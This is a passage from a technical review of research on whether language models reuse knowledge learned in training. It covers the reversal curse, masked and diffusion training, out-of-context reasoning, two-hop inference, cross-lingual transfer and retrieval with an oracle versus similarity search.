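This effect was harder to obtain in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100 invented marriages. After training on the forward facts alone, the model's accuracy on the reversed facts was about zero, and adding identity sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy rose to about 50% only when they replaced these with sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. An experiment on parents and children gave a similar result.

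The new wording presents "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two ways of referring to the same person. The model learns that Alice's husband has a wife called Alice, and it can extend this to Bob. But the new wording also gives the model useful information, that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". The result was also fragile, with accuracy of nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

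### Is "wife" the opposite of "husband"?

The proof treats "wife" as minus "husband". This matters for the repair, although it doesn't cause the tie, since the "husband" column affects Alice and Carol equally. If "wife" had no effect on the scores in the second matrix, the "Bob" column alone would decide the answer, and the model would output "Bob" as Bob's wife. The Llama model made this mistake almost every time early in training. The error then became much rarer, but slowly increased again as training went on.

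Ma and colleagues defend the assumption with a well-known finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, provide a more direct test. They trained transformers on invented families with eight relations and checked whether adding a fixed vector to one person's representation led to the relative in question. It did so only for husbands and wives. In the models that could reverse facts, a matrix M described every relation better, with the score

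score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

for a subject s and an object o. Swapping the two people is then equivalent to transposing M, which exchanges its rows and columns, and the transposed "husband" matrix did work as a "wife" matrix.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) likewise represents relations with a matrix, to which it adds an offset. Representing an inverse relation by changing the sign of a vector also creates a logical problem. Friendship is its own inverse, so its vector would have to equal its own negative, which is possible only if every entry is zero. *SEMMA* (2025), which describes a model for knowledge graphs, uses the same change of sign and accepts this flaw because the method works well in practice. The assumption therefore suits marriage, the example in the proof, better than relations in general. Since the Llama model did about as well with parents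 and children, the repair may not depend on this assumption in larger networks.

### Training models to fill in blanks

A more direct solution is to change what the model predicts. Masked training hides some of the tokens in a sentence and trains the model to restore them from the text on both sides. Filling in the blank in "___ is B" gives the model practice at predicting A from B. Early results suggested that this helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

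Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of masked training. One used models that read a sentence in both directions, including BERT. The other used Google's Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, and showed it each sentence with blanks, followed by the full sentence. For the simple reversals dataset, they trained small models from scratch instead. They then repeated the experiment without ever hiding the source entity, which comes first in the training sentence.

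| Dataset | Two-way model | Left-to-right model with blanks | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With ordinary next-token training, scores were close to zero on all three. BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their training method, so the first two columns do not show which kind of masking is better. The last column shows that seeing both sides of a sentence helped only when the model had to predict the source from the rest. On the simple reversals, the two-way model succeeded reliably only when training hid both the source and the target at least some of the time.

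This leaves a puzzle, because the sentence "___ is B" has its blank at the start, while the test sentence "B is ___" has it at the end. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds. In a one-layer version, the amount that B adds to the score for A is

α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is how strongly B suggests A, and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. Training on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B). The sentence "B is ___" uses the same entry, since Y does not depend on word order. The model can therefore reuse what it learned, as long as the blank still pays enough attention to B.

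A model's attention depends on how it tracks position. Some methods add a position signal to each token, which changes the evidence itself, while others adjust only the attention. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences with each approach, and all answered at least 98% of the forward questions correctly. On reversed questions, a model with added position signals scored 11.5%. One with RoPE, the usual method in current language models, scored 43.1%. One with ALiBi, which preserves the attention pattern best, scored 99.8%, while a left-to-right model scored zero.

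The proof covers only one layer and, for RoPE, depends on a statistical assumption about attention that may not hold in practice. It shows which way training pushes the reversed answer but does not predict the final accuracy. Results from larger models are broadly consistent with the proof. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, answered 44% to 48% of the reversed questions about parents and children, compared with about 1% for the similarly sized Qwen2.5.

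### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and read it either way, or it might store each direction separately. In one of two tests for a single representation, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and compared these states across facts. The state for "A is B" was far from the state for its reverse. In the two-way models, it was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

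Next the researchers tested whether the models' states for a fact and its reverse differed in a consistent way. They subtracted one state from the other and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. In the two-way models, it mainly confused reversals with changes to another fact about the same source. The researchers concluded that both kinds of model had probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

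The probe can find only one sort of connection, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear one could exist. Subtraction could also miss a link like the one Kim and colleagues found, where a relation works as a matrix rather than a fixed step. The choice of internal state is also a problem because, just before answering, the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so the two states would differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact.

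The theory of diffusion models nevertheless supports the idea of two entries. In the one-layer model, getting from B to A uses the entry Y(A, B), while getting from A to B uses a different entry, Y(B, A). Each entry serves both word orders but only one direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also suggests that, when a fact is changed in a trained model, the model may be able to represent the reversed fact and still fail to use the update when questioned in the other direction.

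The best evidence for a shared representation of both directions of a relation comes from ordinary next-token models. Kim and colleagues compared a model that had learned to reverse family relations with one that had not. They edited single facts in each, giving a woman a different husband, and both models learned the new fact. The model that could reverse relations usually also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father, while the other almost never did. If the first model had stored the two directions separately, changing one should not have changed the other.

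### An inherent limit or a preferred solution

These results suggest that next-token training allows a model to learn the reverse of a fact but does not require it. The loss on "Alice's husband is Bob" is equally low whether or not the model can name Bob's wife. Whether the model learns the reverse therefore depends on which of many possible solutions gradient descent finds, and by default it finds one in which the model has not learned it.

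Kim and colleagues show that a model's ability to infer missing facts depends on which solution it learns. They gave their models every relation for 500 families and withheld all mentions of mothers and fathers for another 500. Every model learned its training data perfectly. With a weight decay below 1.0, they all failed to infer the missing parents. With higher weight decay, some inferred them with nearly perfect accuracy and others still failed, depending on the random seed. All the models had the same training objective, so the objective can't be the only cause of the failure.

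But these conditions were favorable, because the training data showed the complete pattern for half of the families, and relatives shared a surname, so the model only had to pick the right first name from a family of ten. Berglund and colleagues also included some facts in both orders, though far fewer, and saw no benefit. Nobody has yet shown that a large model can learn to reverse new facts reliably from ordinary text and next-token prediction alone, so the failure is best seen as a strong default.

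When a change in training lets a model recall a fact in reverse, whether this counts as latent learning depends on whether the model practiced the reversed task. Masked training makes the model practice predicting A from B, so most of its success comes from learning that task directly. Only the transfer to a new word order is latent. The results of Ma and colleagues and Kim and colleagues are stronger examples of latent learning, because their models never practiced producing the answers they gave. Even so, the training data had shown those models how the two relations are connected.

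Word order also cannot explain the whole latent learning gap, since models failed the codebooks test, which reverses nothing.

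## When models do use trained knowledge flexibly

Lampinen and colleagues do not dispute that trained networks generalize well in many ways. Their claim is only about reusing a specific past experience for a sufficiently different task. But several experiments seem to show language models doing this. Whether they are counterexamples depends on how often the models succeed and whether the models could have reached the answer without the inference being tested.

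### The same facts in context and in training

The most direct test compares fine-tuning a model on information with placing the same information in that model's context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of invented facts. The context contained either the whole set or a large sample of it. They then checked which of several possible answers had the highest probability under the model.

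On the fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiment, the model matched descriptions to names almost perfectly when the facts were in context, but almost never after fine-tuning. Random guessing among the four names would have scored higher. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, so its near-zero score reflects this bias as well as its failure to reverse the facts.

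The gap was smaller for 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Context helped less here, perhaps because models struggle to use a long context full of unfamiliar words. Accuracy in context also fell on the celebrity test when the celebrities had nonsense names.

The next test used syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning, it scored above chance, but it did much better with the facts in context. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on word associations. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words go together. These associations give wrong answers to most other kinds of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

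The richest of the tests, the semantic structure test, describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The facts follow a real hierarchy, but invented words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The test has four kinds of question, shown here with real words:

| Kind of question | What training includes | What the model must recognize | Benefit of context over fine-tuning |
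|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Dogs are a type of mammal | The same fact in other words, in the same direction | Some |
| Reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal | Mammals include dogs | Larger |
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded | Dogs are warm-blooded | Larger |
| Category holdout | Only one fact about dogs, that they are mammals | Anything that follows from it | Minimal |

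The small gap on category holdouts says little about latent learning, because these questions stayed difficult even with the facts in view.

Context also helps only if a model is good at using it. On some questions, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found another limit when they taught 18 open models artificial languages defined by formal grammars. Fine-tuning worked better than context for recognizing new strings from the same language, and the two worked equally well for related languages.

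Gradient descent is well suited to learning a grammar, because the pattern is shared by up to 1,024 examples and no single example matters. Similarly, after fine-tuning, Gemini could apply an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions to new combinations of expression types about as well as to familiar ones. The gap therefore seems to affect particular facts more than general rules.

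### Eagles, birds and wings

Fine-tuned Gemini failed completely on the reversals about celebrities but did better than chance on those in the semantic structure test, probably because the facts in that test support one another.

Suppose a model's training text says that eagles are birds and that many other birds have wings, but never that eagles have wings. The model could infer the missing fact from the category, or it could rely on an associative cue, a statistical regularity that leads to the right answer without the inference. "Eagle" appears in similar sentences to "bird", and "bird" often appears with "wings", so the model may assign a high probability to "eagles have wings". Associations can also help with reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may assign a higher probability to "eagles are a type of bird" if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

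To examine the effect of such cues, Lampinen and colleagues built a larger version of the test for their latent learning paper, with 1,100 entities and 11,000 documents. They trained small transformers on it from scratch and gave 64 possible answers to each question, so guessing would score under 2%. The cues were strong in one version, while in the other the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one.

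Suppose the question is what eagles have, and the choices are wings, fins, wheels and roots. Knowing that eagles are birdlike is enough to answer it. That knowledge isn't enough if the question is what eagles eat and the choices are fish, seeds, nectar and insects, because each choice is correct for some bird.

Models without retrieval did fairly well even on reversals when the cues were strong, but did worse when the cues were weaker. Some of the drop is probably because the questions were harder, since models that had relevant documents in context also did worse. The experiment shows that association can produce apparent latent learning, but not exactly how much of the success it explains.

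Association is still useful for models trained on ordinary text. Most facts about a newly discovered bird can be guessed from facts about other birds, so a model may often give correct answers that it was never taught. Association helps much less with facts specific to one person or thing, such as who taught Aristotle.

### A chatbot that answers in German

Some models act on descriptions they have read in training, without seeing any examples of the behavior described. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) called this out-of-context reasoning, meaning the use of information from training that is absent from the prompt. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for example, answered in German, and Aardvark replied to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of these chatbots and then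 asked the models to respond as each one.

After fine-tuning on one description of each chatbot repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the model scored 17%. This is an average over seven different tasks, so a model that did one perfectly and failed the rest would score 14%. The models could recall the descriptions much more easily than they could act on them.

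In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. To answer in German, the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best average score was 9%, but with one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German answers. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations might be enough, from "Latent" to "Pangolin" to "German". The two explanations are hard to separate here because the model should answer every question in German, so it only needs to become more likely to write German when the company's name appears. Tasks such as giving the right calling code are better evidence because the answer changes with the question.

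### Facts that conflict with examples

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, made the test stricter by using descriptions that went against a pattern in the examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refused to give advice about body parts but gave it about objects such as chairs. They also included statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts missing from the conversations. The advice always began with "Sure" and the refusals with "Sorry", so they could measure the effect of the statements as

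effect = log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

The average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to raising the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. But a shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to just under 2%. Either way, the model would still almost always refuse.

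The effects were larger in a second experiment, which used profiles of teachers as examples. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men. Separate statements said that nearly all the teachers in one European country, absent from the examples, were women. For Llama-2 7B the effect was 1.46, enough to raise the probability of a female teacher from 20% to about 52%. For the largest GPT-3 model the effect was 0.52, enough to raise that probability to about 30%. A model that fully followed the statements would give about 90%.

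Meinke and Evans then checked whether the models were simply matching words. They replaced "female" with "women" in the statements, asked about capital cities instead of countries, and trained models on statements about cities before asking about the country. The effects usually shrank but stayed positive, which makes simple word matching an unlikely explanation. The results show that the models connected meanings, but they could have done so by association or by reasoning, since "women" is associated with "female" and Rome with Italy.

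### Running a program from memory

Association is a much weaker explanation for models that carry out procedures. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of invented functions, then asked for the output on particular numbers. Suppose a function called zibble multiplies a number by 3, adds 4 and returns the remainder after division by 7. It turns 2 into 3 and 5 into 5. A model that only associated the name "zibble" with one number could not get both answers right.

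The most successful training had two stages. First, the model saw the code for 100 functions together with examples of their inputs and outputs. It then saw the code for 100 other functions without examples, and it was tested only on this second set. Qwen3-14B gave the correct output 37% of the time. Either stage alone led to little or no success. Models were still more reliable when the code was in context.

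Some models could also give the output without writing out the steps, though less accurately. In a related experiment, models that had seen only the rules of an invented grammar produced valid sentences far more often than chance, again without intermediate steps.

Cook and colleagues describe this as a form of latent learning, and it is the strongest of the three counterexamples. It also makes the small transformers' failure on the codebooks test more puzzling. Unlike those small models, Qwen3 had already learned from a vast amount of text and code. That training may have taught it to store a procedure in a usable form, but no experiment has yet isolated this cause.

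### How much low success rates matter

Lampinen and colleagues also point out that success rates in such studies are usually low. This is a fair defense of their claim that models mostly lack latent learning, since even 37% is far from reliable. But it is a weak reason to dismiss the counterexamples, because a model that runs unfamiliar functions correctly a third of the time has clearly learned something beyond the text of the code.

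Low scores can also have causes other than a latent learning gap. Berglund and colleagues found that smaller models did worse on the chatbots' tasks even with the descriptions in the prompt, so part of their failure was a lack of skill.

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, can also make a behavior common when a model has learned it from a description but rarely shows it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews as Pangolin. The model could earn up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 for writing in German, though the prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, 88% of its answers were in German. A control model that was not trained on Pangolin's description did not learn to write in German.

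### Combining two facts

Models often fail when an answer requires two facts that they learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer. Training also included 450 sets of facts with the two-step answers supplied, so that the models could learn to combine facts.

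On the other 243 sets, all four models could recall the individual facts but answered the combined questions no better than chance. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step. Storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help, nor did training the model to represent the spouse internally before answering.

Llama 3 8B combined two facts at above-chance rates when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20% of the time when only the first fact was invented and the second was real. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. The model answered about 65% of direct questions about such real facts correctly, so it often failed to use facts it could recall when asked directly.

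Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one familiar fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer transformers on symbolic facts. The models learned every fact individually but practiced two-step questions that used only some of them. They could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the practiced group, even if the first did not. If the second fact had never served as a second step, their accuracy stayed near chance.

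This seems to happen because the model looks up a fact in different layers depending on the question. To find where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers identify Hay, and the upper layers must then look up Hay's birthplace. When the question is where Hay was born, the lower layers find the city and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Training on that single fact therefore never teaches the upper layers to look up the birthplace. Real facts about Scala may not have this problem if the model's original training text used them in many ways, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

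To fix this, they ran the same four layers twice, so that anything the layers learned for the first step was also available for the second. Models with this looped design succeeded on all the kinds of two-step question. This is evidence that some failures to reuse knowledge come from the network's design and not from gradient descent alone.

Some two-step failures don't involve stored knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on questions whose facts were all in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

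### Facts learned in another language

Models often fail to use a fact learned in one language when working in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studied an English model that was later trained on Persian, which has a different script and almost no shared vocabulary. A correct answer in Persian might come from the Persian training text or from a superficial cue, so the researchers changed the training data to block both routes. Only a small fraction of the knowledge learned in English then carried over. Facts about Persian culture and places transferred less than general facts.

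A model that gives the same answer in two languages may have learned it separately in each. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier evidence that knowledge that looks consistent across languages is often stored separately for each one. Researchers therefore need to control which language a fact appears in. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) does this by inserting 2,048 invented facts into the training text.

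A model that fails to answer a question may still be able to recall the fact when prompted differently. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that prompting a model to explore a question through other languages recovered facts that ordinary questions did not, with no change to its weights. This fits the view that access to trained knowledge depends on the cue. But the method also improved recall of facts available in the language of the question, so some apparent failures to transfer knowledge between languages may be ordinary failures of recall.

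### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

| Study | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, chatbots | GPT-3 up to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA-1 7B and 13B | Larger models did better |
| Meinke and Evans, conflicting facts | GPT-3 from 0.4 to 175 billion, Llama-2 7B and 13B | Little improvement |
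| Lampinen and colleagues, fine-tuning and context | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Flash-8B | The smaller model used context less well |
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | All at chance |
| Cook and colleagues, functions | Qwen3 4B to 14B, Llama 3 1B to 8B, GPT-4o | Larger models did better |

The reversal experiments include somewhat newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, and the mixed effects of size make it hard to predict how those models would perform. Balesni and colleagues also compared several frontier models of their time on two-step questions about real people and things. The advantage of writing out the steps seemed to shrink as models grew, which could mean that larger models are better at combining facts or that they have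 memorized more of the answers.

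## Placing past experiences back in context

The small transformers that could not encode D C D from memory succeeded when the codebook's definition was in their context. This suggests saving the documents a model trains on and putting the relevant one in the model's context when a question needs it. In the notation used earlier, retrieval replaces the empty context x′ with the original input x. Models usually fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" on its own, but they usually succeed when the prompt is "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" The weights don't have to change, and nobody has to guess in advance which questions will come up.

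Placing past experiences back in context works only if models use text in their context more flexibly than text they trained on. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that they might, because earlier sentences in a document help to predict later ones in many different ways, so a model predicts text better if it can use its context flexibly. The information that the weights store from a document, by contrast, may stay closer to the document's original task and format.

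### The oracle retrieval procedure

In oracle retrieval, the experimenter guarantees that a relevant experience is among those the model receives. Lampinen and colleagues supplied such experiences during both training and testing. In the text tasks, the procedure for each document was as follows:

1. Take at least one stored document with information relevant to the current one. For an exercise with codebook K17, that could be the definition of K17.
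2. Add irrelevant documents, sampled uniformly at random, as distractors. The total came to between three and seven documents, depending on the task.
3. Place them all before the current document and run the whole sequence through the network with its present weights.
4. Calculate the loss on the current document only, and update the weights.

In the toy version of the codebooks test, the context might contain the definition of K52, the definition of K17, an exercise for K08 and finally "K17, encode D C D". The model has to find K17's definition among the other documents and look up C and D in it. It cannot copy a finished answer, because no training document encodes C or D with K17. Likewise, the oracle can supply only the forward versions of the 200 reversals withheld from training.

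Retrieval makes the input much longer. For the codebooks, the maximum length rose from 256 to 2,048 tokens, enough for the current document and seven retrieved ones. For the simple reversals, it rose from 32 to 128 tokens, enough for the current document and three retrieved ones.

The loss for a document with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, preceded by retrieved documents r₁ to r_k, is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | r₁, …, r_k, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

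The sum covers only the tokens of the current document, as it does for a model without retrieval, so both models are trained to predict the same number of tokens in the same number of steps. If the loss had also covered the retrieved documents, the retrieval model could have been trained to predict up to eight times as many tokens per step, and this extra training might have explained any advantage.

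The retrieved documents still influence what the model learns. A transformer converts each retrieved token into internal vectors, which the tokens of the current document use through attention. The loss therefore depends on how the network processed the retrieved text, and gradient descent adjusts that processing too. When K17's definition is a retrieved document, the model is trained to process it in a way that helps with the exercise, but not to recite it.

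### Results on the text tasks

On the codebooks and the simple reversals, models with and without retrieval both passed the ordinary tests, such as recalling definitions and encoding new strings of practiced symbols. The models with retrieval also did very well on the latent tests, where those without it scored close to zero. Each result comes from four training runs.

Retrieval helped much less on the semantic structure test, which used articles about a hierarchy of animals and objects. When associative cues were strong, both kinds of model did fairly well, so retrieval could add little. When the cues were weaker, retrieval had a clearer but still limited advantage.

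Lampinen and colleagues think this is because the articles lack clean examples of working out one statement from another. The other two datasets have many such examples, in the combined codebook documents and the paired reversals. The difficulty of the questions may also have contributed, since the hardest questions in this test remained difficult in the earlier experiments with Gemini even with the facts in context.

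### Learning to use a retrieved document

To test their explanation, Lampinen and colleagues removed these within-document examples from the simple reversals and the codebooks and trained new models with oracle retrieval. The models answered only about 12% of the latent reversals correctly and scored about 6% on latent encoding. This is better than models without retrieval, but still poor given that retrieval supplied the necessary information. The models still did well on the ordinary codebook tests.

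The result is surprising because retrieval should provide similar practice. When the current document contains a reversed fact and the oracle supplies the forward version, the model sees the same pair as before, but split between two documents. The experiments don't establish why this is not enough. Memorization may be part of the reason, since reading the retrieved document no longer improves the model's predictions once it has memorized the practiced facts. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model could also memorize pairs that appear side by side. The distractors may also make the connection between the two facts harder to discover.

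Other research also suggests that networks must learn to use their context. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave small transformers a task in which each colored animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with the color determining one coordinate and the animal the other. The network saw the places of 9 of the 25 combinations and had to infer the other 16. An untrained network could not use the examples in its context. Training on the nine examples through weight updates taught it those nine but not the other 16. After practicing on 12,000 similar tasks, however, a network could solve new ones almost perfectly from context alone, provided that related examples appeared together.

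Ordinary text may already provide this practice. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that phrases with similar templates often occur close together, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". It proposes that such pairs are critical to how language models acquire in-context learning. If so, a commercial model trained on a vast range of documents should already be able to use a retrieved one, and the low scores of 12% and 6% matter most for networks that learn from narrow data.

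### Ruling out simpler explanations

Besides changing the information available to the model, retrieval adds text to each training step. The extra text might improve learning because gradients pass through the retrieved documents, even though the loss ignores them. But the larger training batches that Lampinen and colleagues tried without retrieval, described earlier, did not close the gap.

Retrieval might also help by adding variety. A model with retrieval sees the same fact after many different combinations of documents, which might lead it to store the fact less rigidly. To check this, the researchers repeated the simple reversals experiment with only irrelevant documents in both training and testing. The models failed on the latent reversals and did slightly worse than usual on the forward facts. Their inputs still contained several retrieved documents, so neither variety nor longer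 input alone can explain the benefit, which depended on having the relevant document.

In an experiment added to the version of the paper published in June 2026, Lampinen and colleagues found that test performance fell as they retrieved more documents from a dataset of fixed size. Retrieving a large part of the dataset is therefore a poor substitute for choosing documents well, even when the relevant one is included.

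### The comparison with ordinary retrieval

Engineers have used retrieval-augmented generation since 2020, and Lampinen and colleagues concede that at some level their result restates its known usefulness. But they argue that earlier researchers generally did not ask which kinds of generalization retrieval supports. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the retrieved passage gives the year. Training the model on that passage might have worked just as well, so this success doesn't show anything special about retrieval. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, retrieval made little difference on questions in the trained format but a very large difference on latent ones.

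This is a good reply, but the positive result is still less surprising than it may seem, because models without retrieval could already encode withheld symbols when the definition was in the same document. Oracle retrieval moves the definition to a separate document and adds distractors, which makes the task only somewhat harder. Retrieval's failure when there are no within-document examples is more informative, because it shows that supplying the right text is not always enough.

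In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary retrieval under unusually controlled conditions. They trained language models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then tested them on nine standard question sets. Their experiment differs from the oracle experiment in several ways.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
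|---|---|---|
| Choice of documents | The experimenter guarantees a relevant one | A search program supplies the five best matches |
| Contents of the store | The model's own training documents | Web text the model has or has not trained on |
| Use of retrieval | Training and testing | Testing only |
| Questions | Separated into ordinary and latent | Standard questions on science, general knowledge and reasoning |

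For their larger models, Singh and colleagues compared a store of unseen text with a store of text from the model's own training. This let them divide the gain from retrieval into two parts:

gain from unseen text = access benefit + novelty premium

The access benefit is the gain from retrieving text the model has already trained on, and the novelty premium is the additional gain from retrieving unseen text instead. If familiar passages improved a score by 8 points and unseen ones by 10, the access benefit would be 8 and the premium 2. In the experiments, the access benefit made up 72% to 92% of the total gain, so retrieval helped these models mostly by making familiar text usable again.

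One would expect this if models cannot fully use what they have trained on, but a latent learning gap is only one possible reason. A model that has read a fact once may not have memorized it. In the codebooks test, the model's ability to recite the definition rules out that explanation, but the standard questions include no such check.

Another of their results suggests that some of the gain does not come from recalling a particular document. They tested stores of up to 20 tokens per model parameter, but a store with just one token per parameter produced a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion tokens, or 1% of the largest training set. A sample that small will often lack the page that states a rare fact, so part of the improvement probably comes from passages on the same general subject.

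The value of retrieval also depended on the model. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more in larger models with more training. A passage can make the right answer more likely without making it the most likely option, for instance if it mentions several of the options. Larger models may be better at telling which option the passage supports.

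### What an oracle can and cannot show

An oracle separates the problem of finding an experience from the problem of using it. If a model succeeds only with the oracle, the stored experience and the model's ability to use context are together sufficient, so better search could in principle close the gap without changing how the network learns. If a model fails even with the oracle, as models often did without within-document examples, better search alone will not help.

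Success with an oracle doesn't show that any practical system could find the right document, because the experimenter already knows what the question requires and chooses the document accordingly. Someone planning dinner for a guest with a nut allergy needs to remember that a certain sauce contains cashews, but nothing in the request mentions the sauce. Most of the inference in that case is recognizing that the old fact matters. The text tasks make this step easy, because K17's definition contains the same identifier as the exercise, and "Who taught Aristotle?" shares two words with its source. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately avoided the problem of search, and note that people also fail to recall things when they need them.

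The assumption of near-perfect retrieval is sometimes close to reality. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compares models that answer from memory with models given the correct source text, which amounts to oracle retrieval. According to the paper, modern retrieval systems reportedly come close to this on its factual questions, but simple retrieval falls short on complex or indirect questions, which are the most likely to depend on latent information.

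### Flexible use and lasting storage

Having the answer in context can also prevent a model from learning it in its weights. In the simple table of scores used to explain the reversal curse, one training step on "A B" raised the score for B after A by 0.75. If a document in the context had already raised the probability of B to 99%, the same step would add only 0.01. A model that uses its context better makes smaller errors, so training changes its weights less.

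Russin and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off by randomly blocking a network's attention to examples in its context while it learned the grid task. When they blocked examples more often, the network became worse at inferring new places from a few examples, learned more slowly and made more errors. But it later remembered the examples better when its context was empty. They compare this to findings that people learn more slowly when their working memory is heavily loaded but retain more of what they learn.

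The same thing happens in much larger language models. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items, such as a report that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A model that has learned this item can work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on questions and answers about the news. When they put the news item in the context before each training question, the models learned almost nothing that they could use later without it. They call this effect contextual shadowing and found it at every model size they tested.

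Learning information in the weights can also interfere with a model's use of context. Park and colleagues found that as models got better at answering questions about the news from memory, they sometimes got worse at answering when the news was in their context. The researchers could not identify the cause of this decline, but longer training often reversed it.

An external store can avoid the trade-off because it keeps an experience indefinitely without changing the weights, and the model can use that experience flexibly whenever it returns to the context. But training with relevant documents in context may leave the model more dependent on them. Lampinen and colleagues tested their retrieval models with retrieval switched on, so their results do not show how well those models would perform if retrieval found nothing useful.

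## Finding the right experience without an oracle

A system without an oracle has to decide what to store, how to index it, when to search and how many results to place in the context. A mistake at any of these points can cost it the benefit that an oracle provides. Three scores show how much of that benefit is left:

share kept = (real retrieval − no retrieval) ÷ (oracle − no retrieval)

If a model scores 20% without retrieval, 80% with an oracle and 50% with a real search program, the search program provides half of the oracle's improvement. In recent tests this share ranges from under 20% to over 90%, depending mainly on whether the query resembles the experience needed to answer it.

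### Similarity search

Most systems search by similarity. An encoder, usually a separate network, turns each stored text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a query q arrives, the system encodes it too and compares it with each stored text m:

similarity(q, m) = φ(q) · φ(m) ÷ (‖φ(q)‖ × ‖φ(m)‖)

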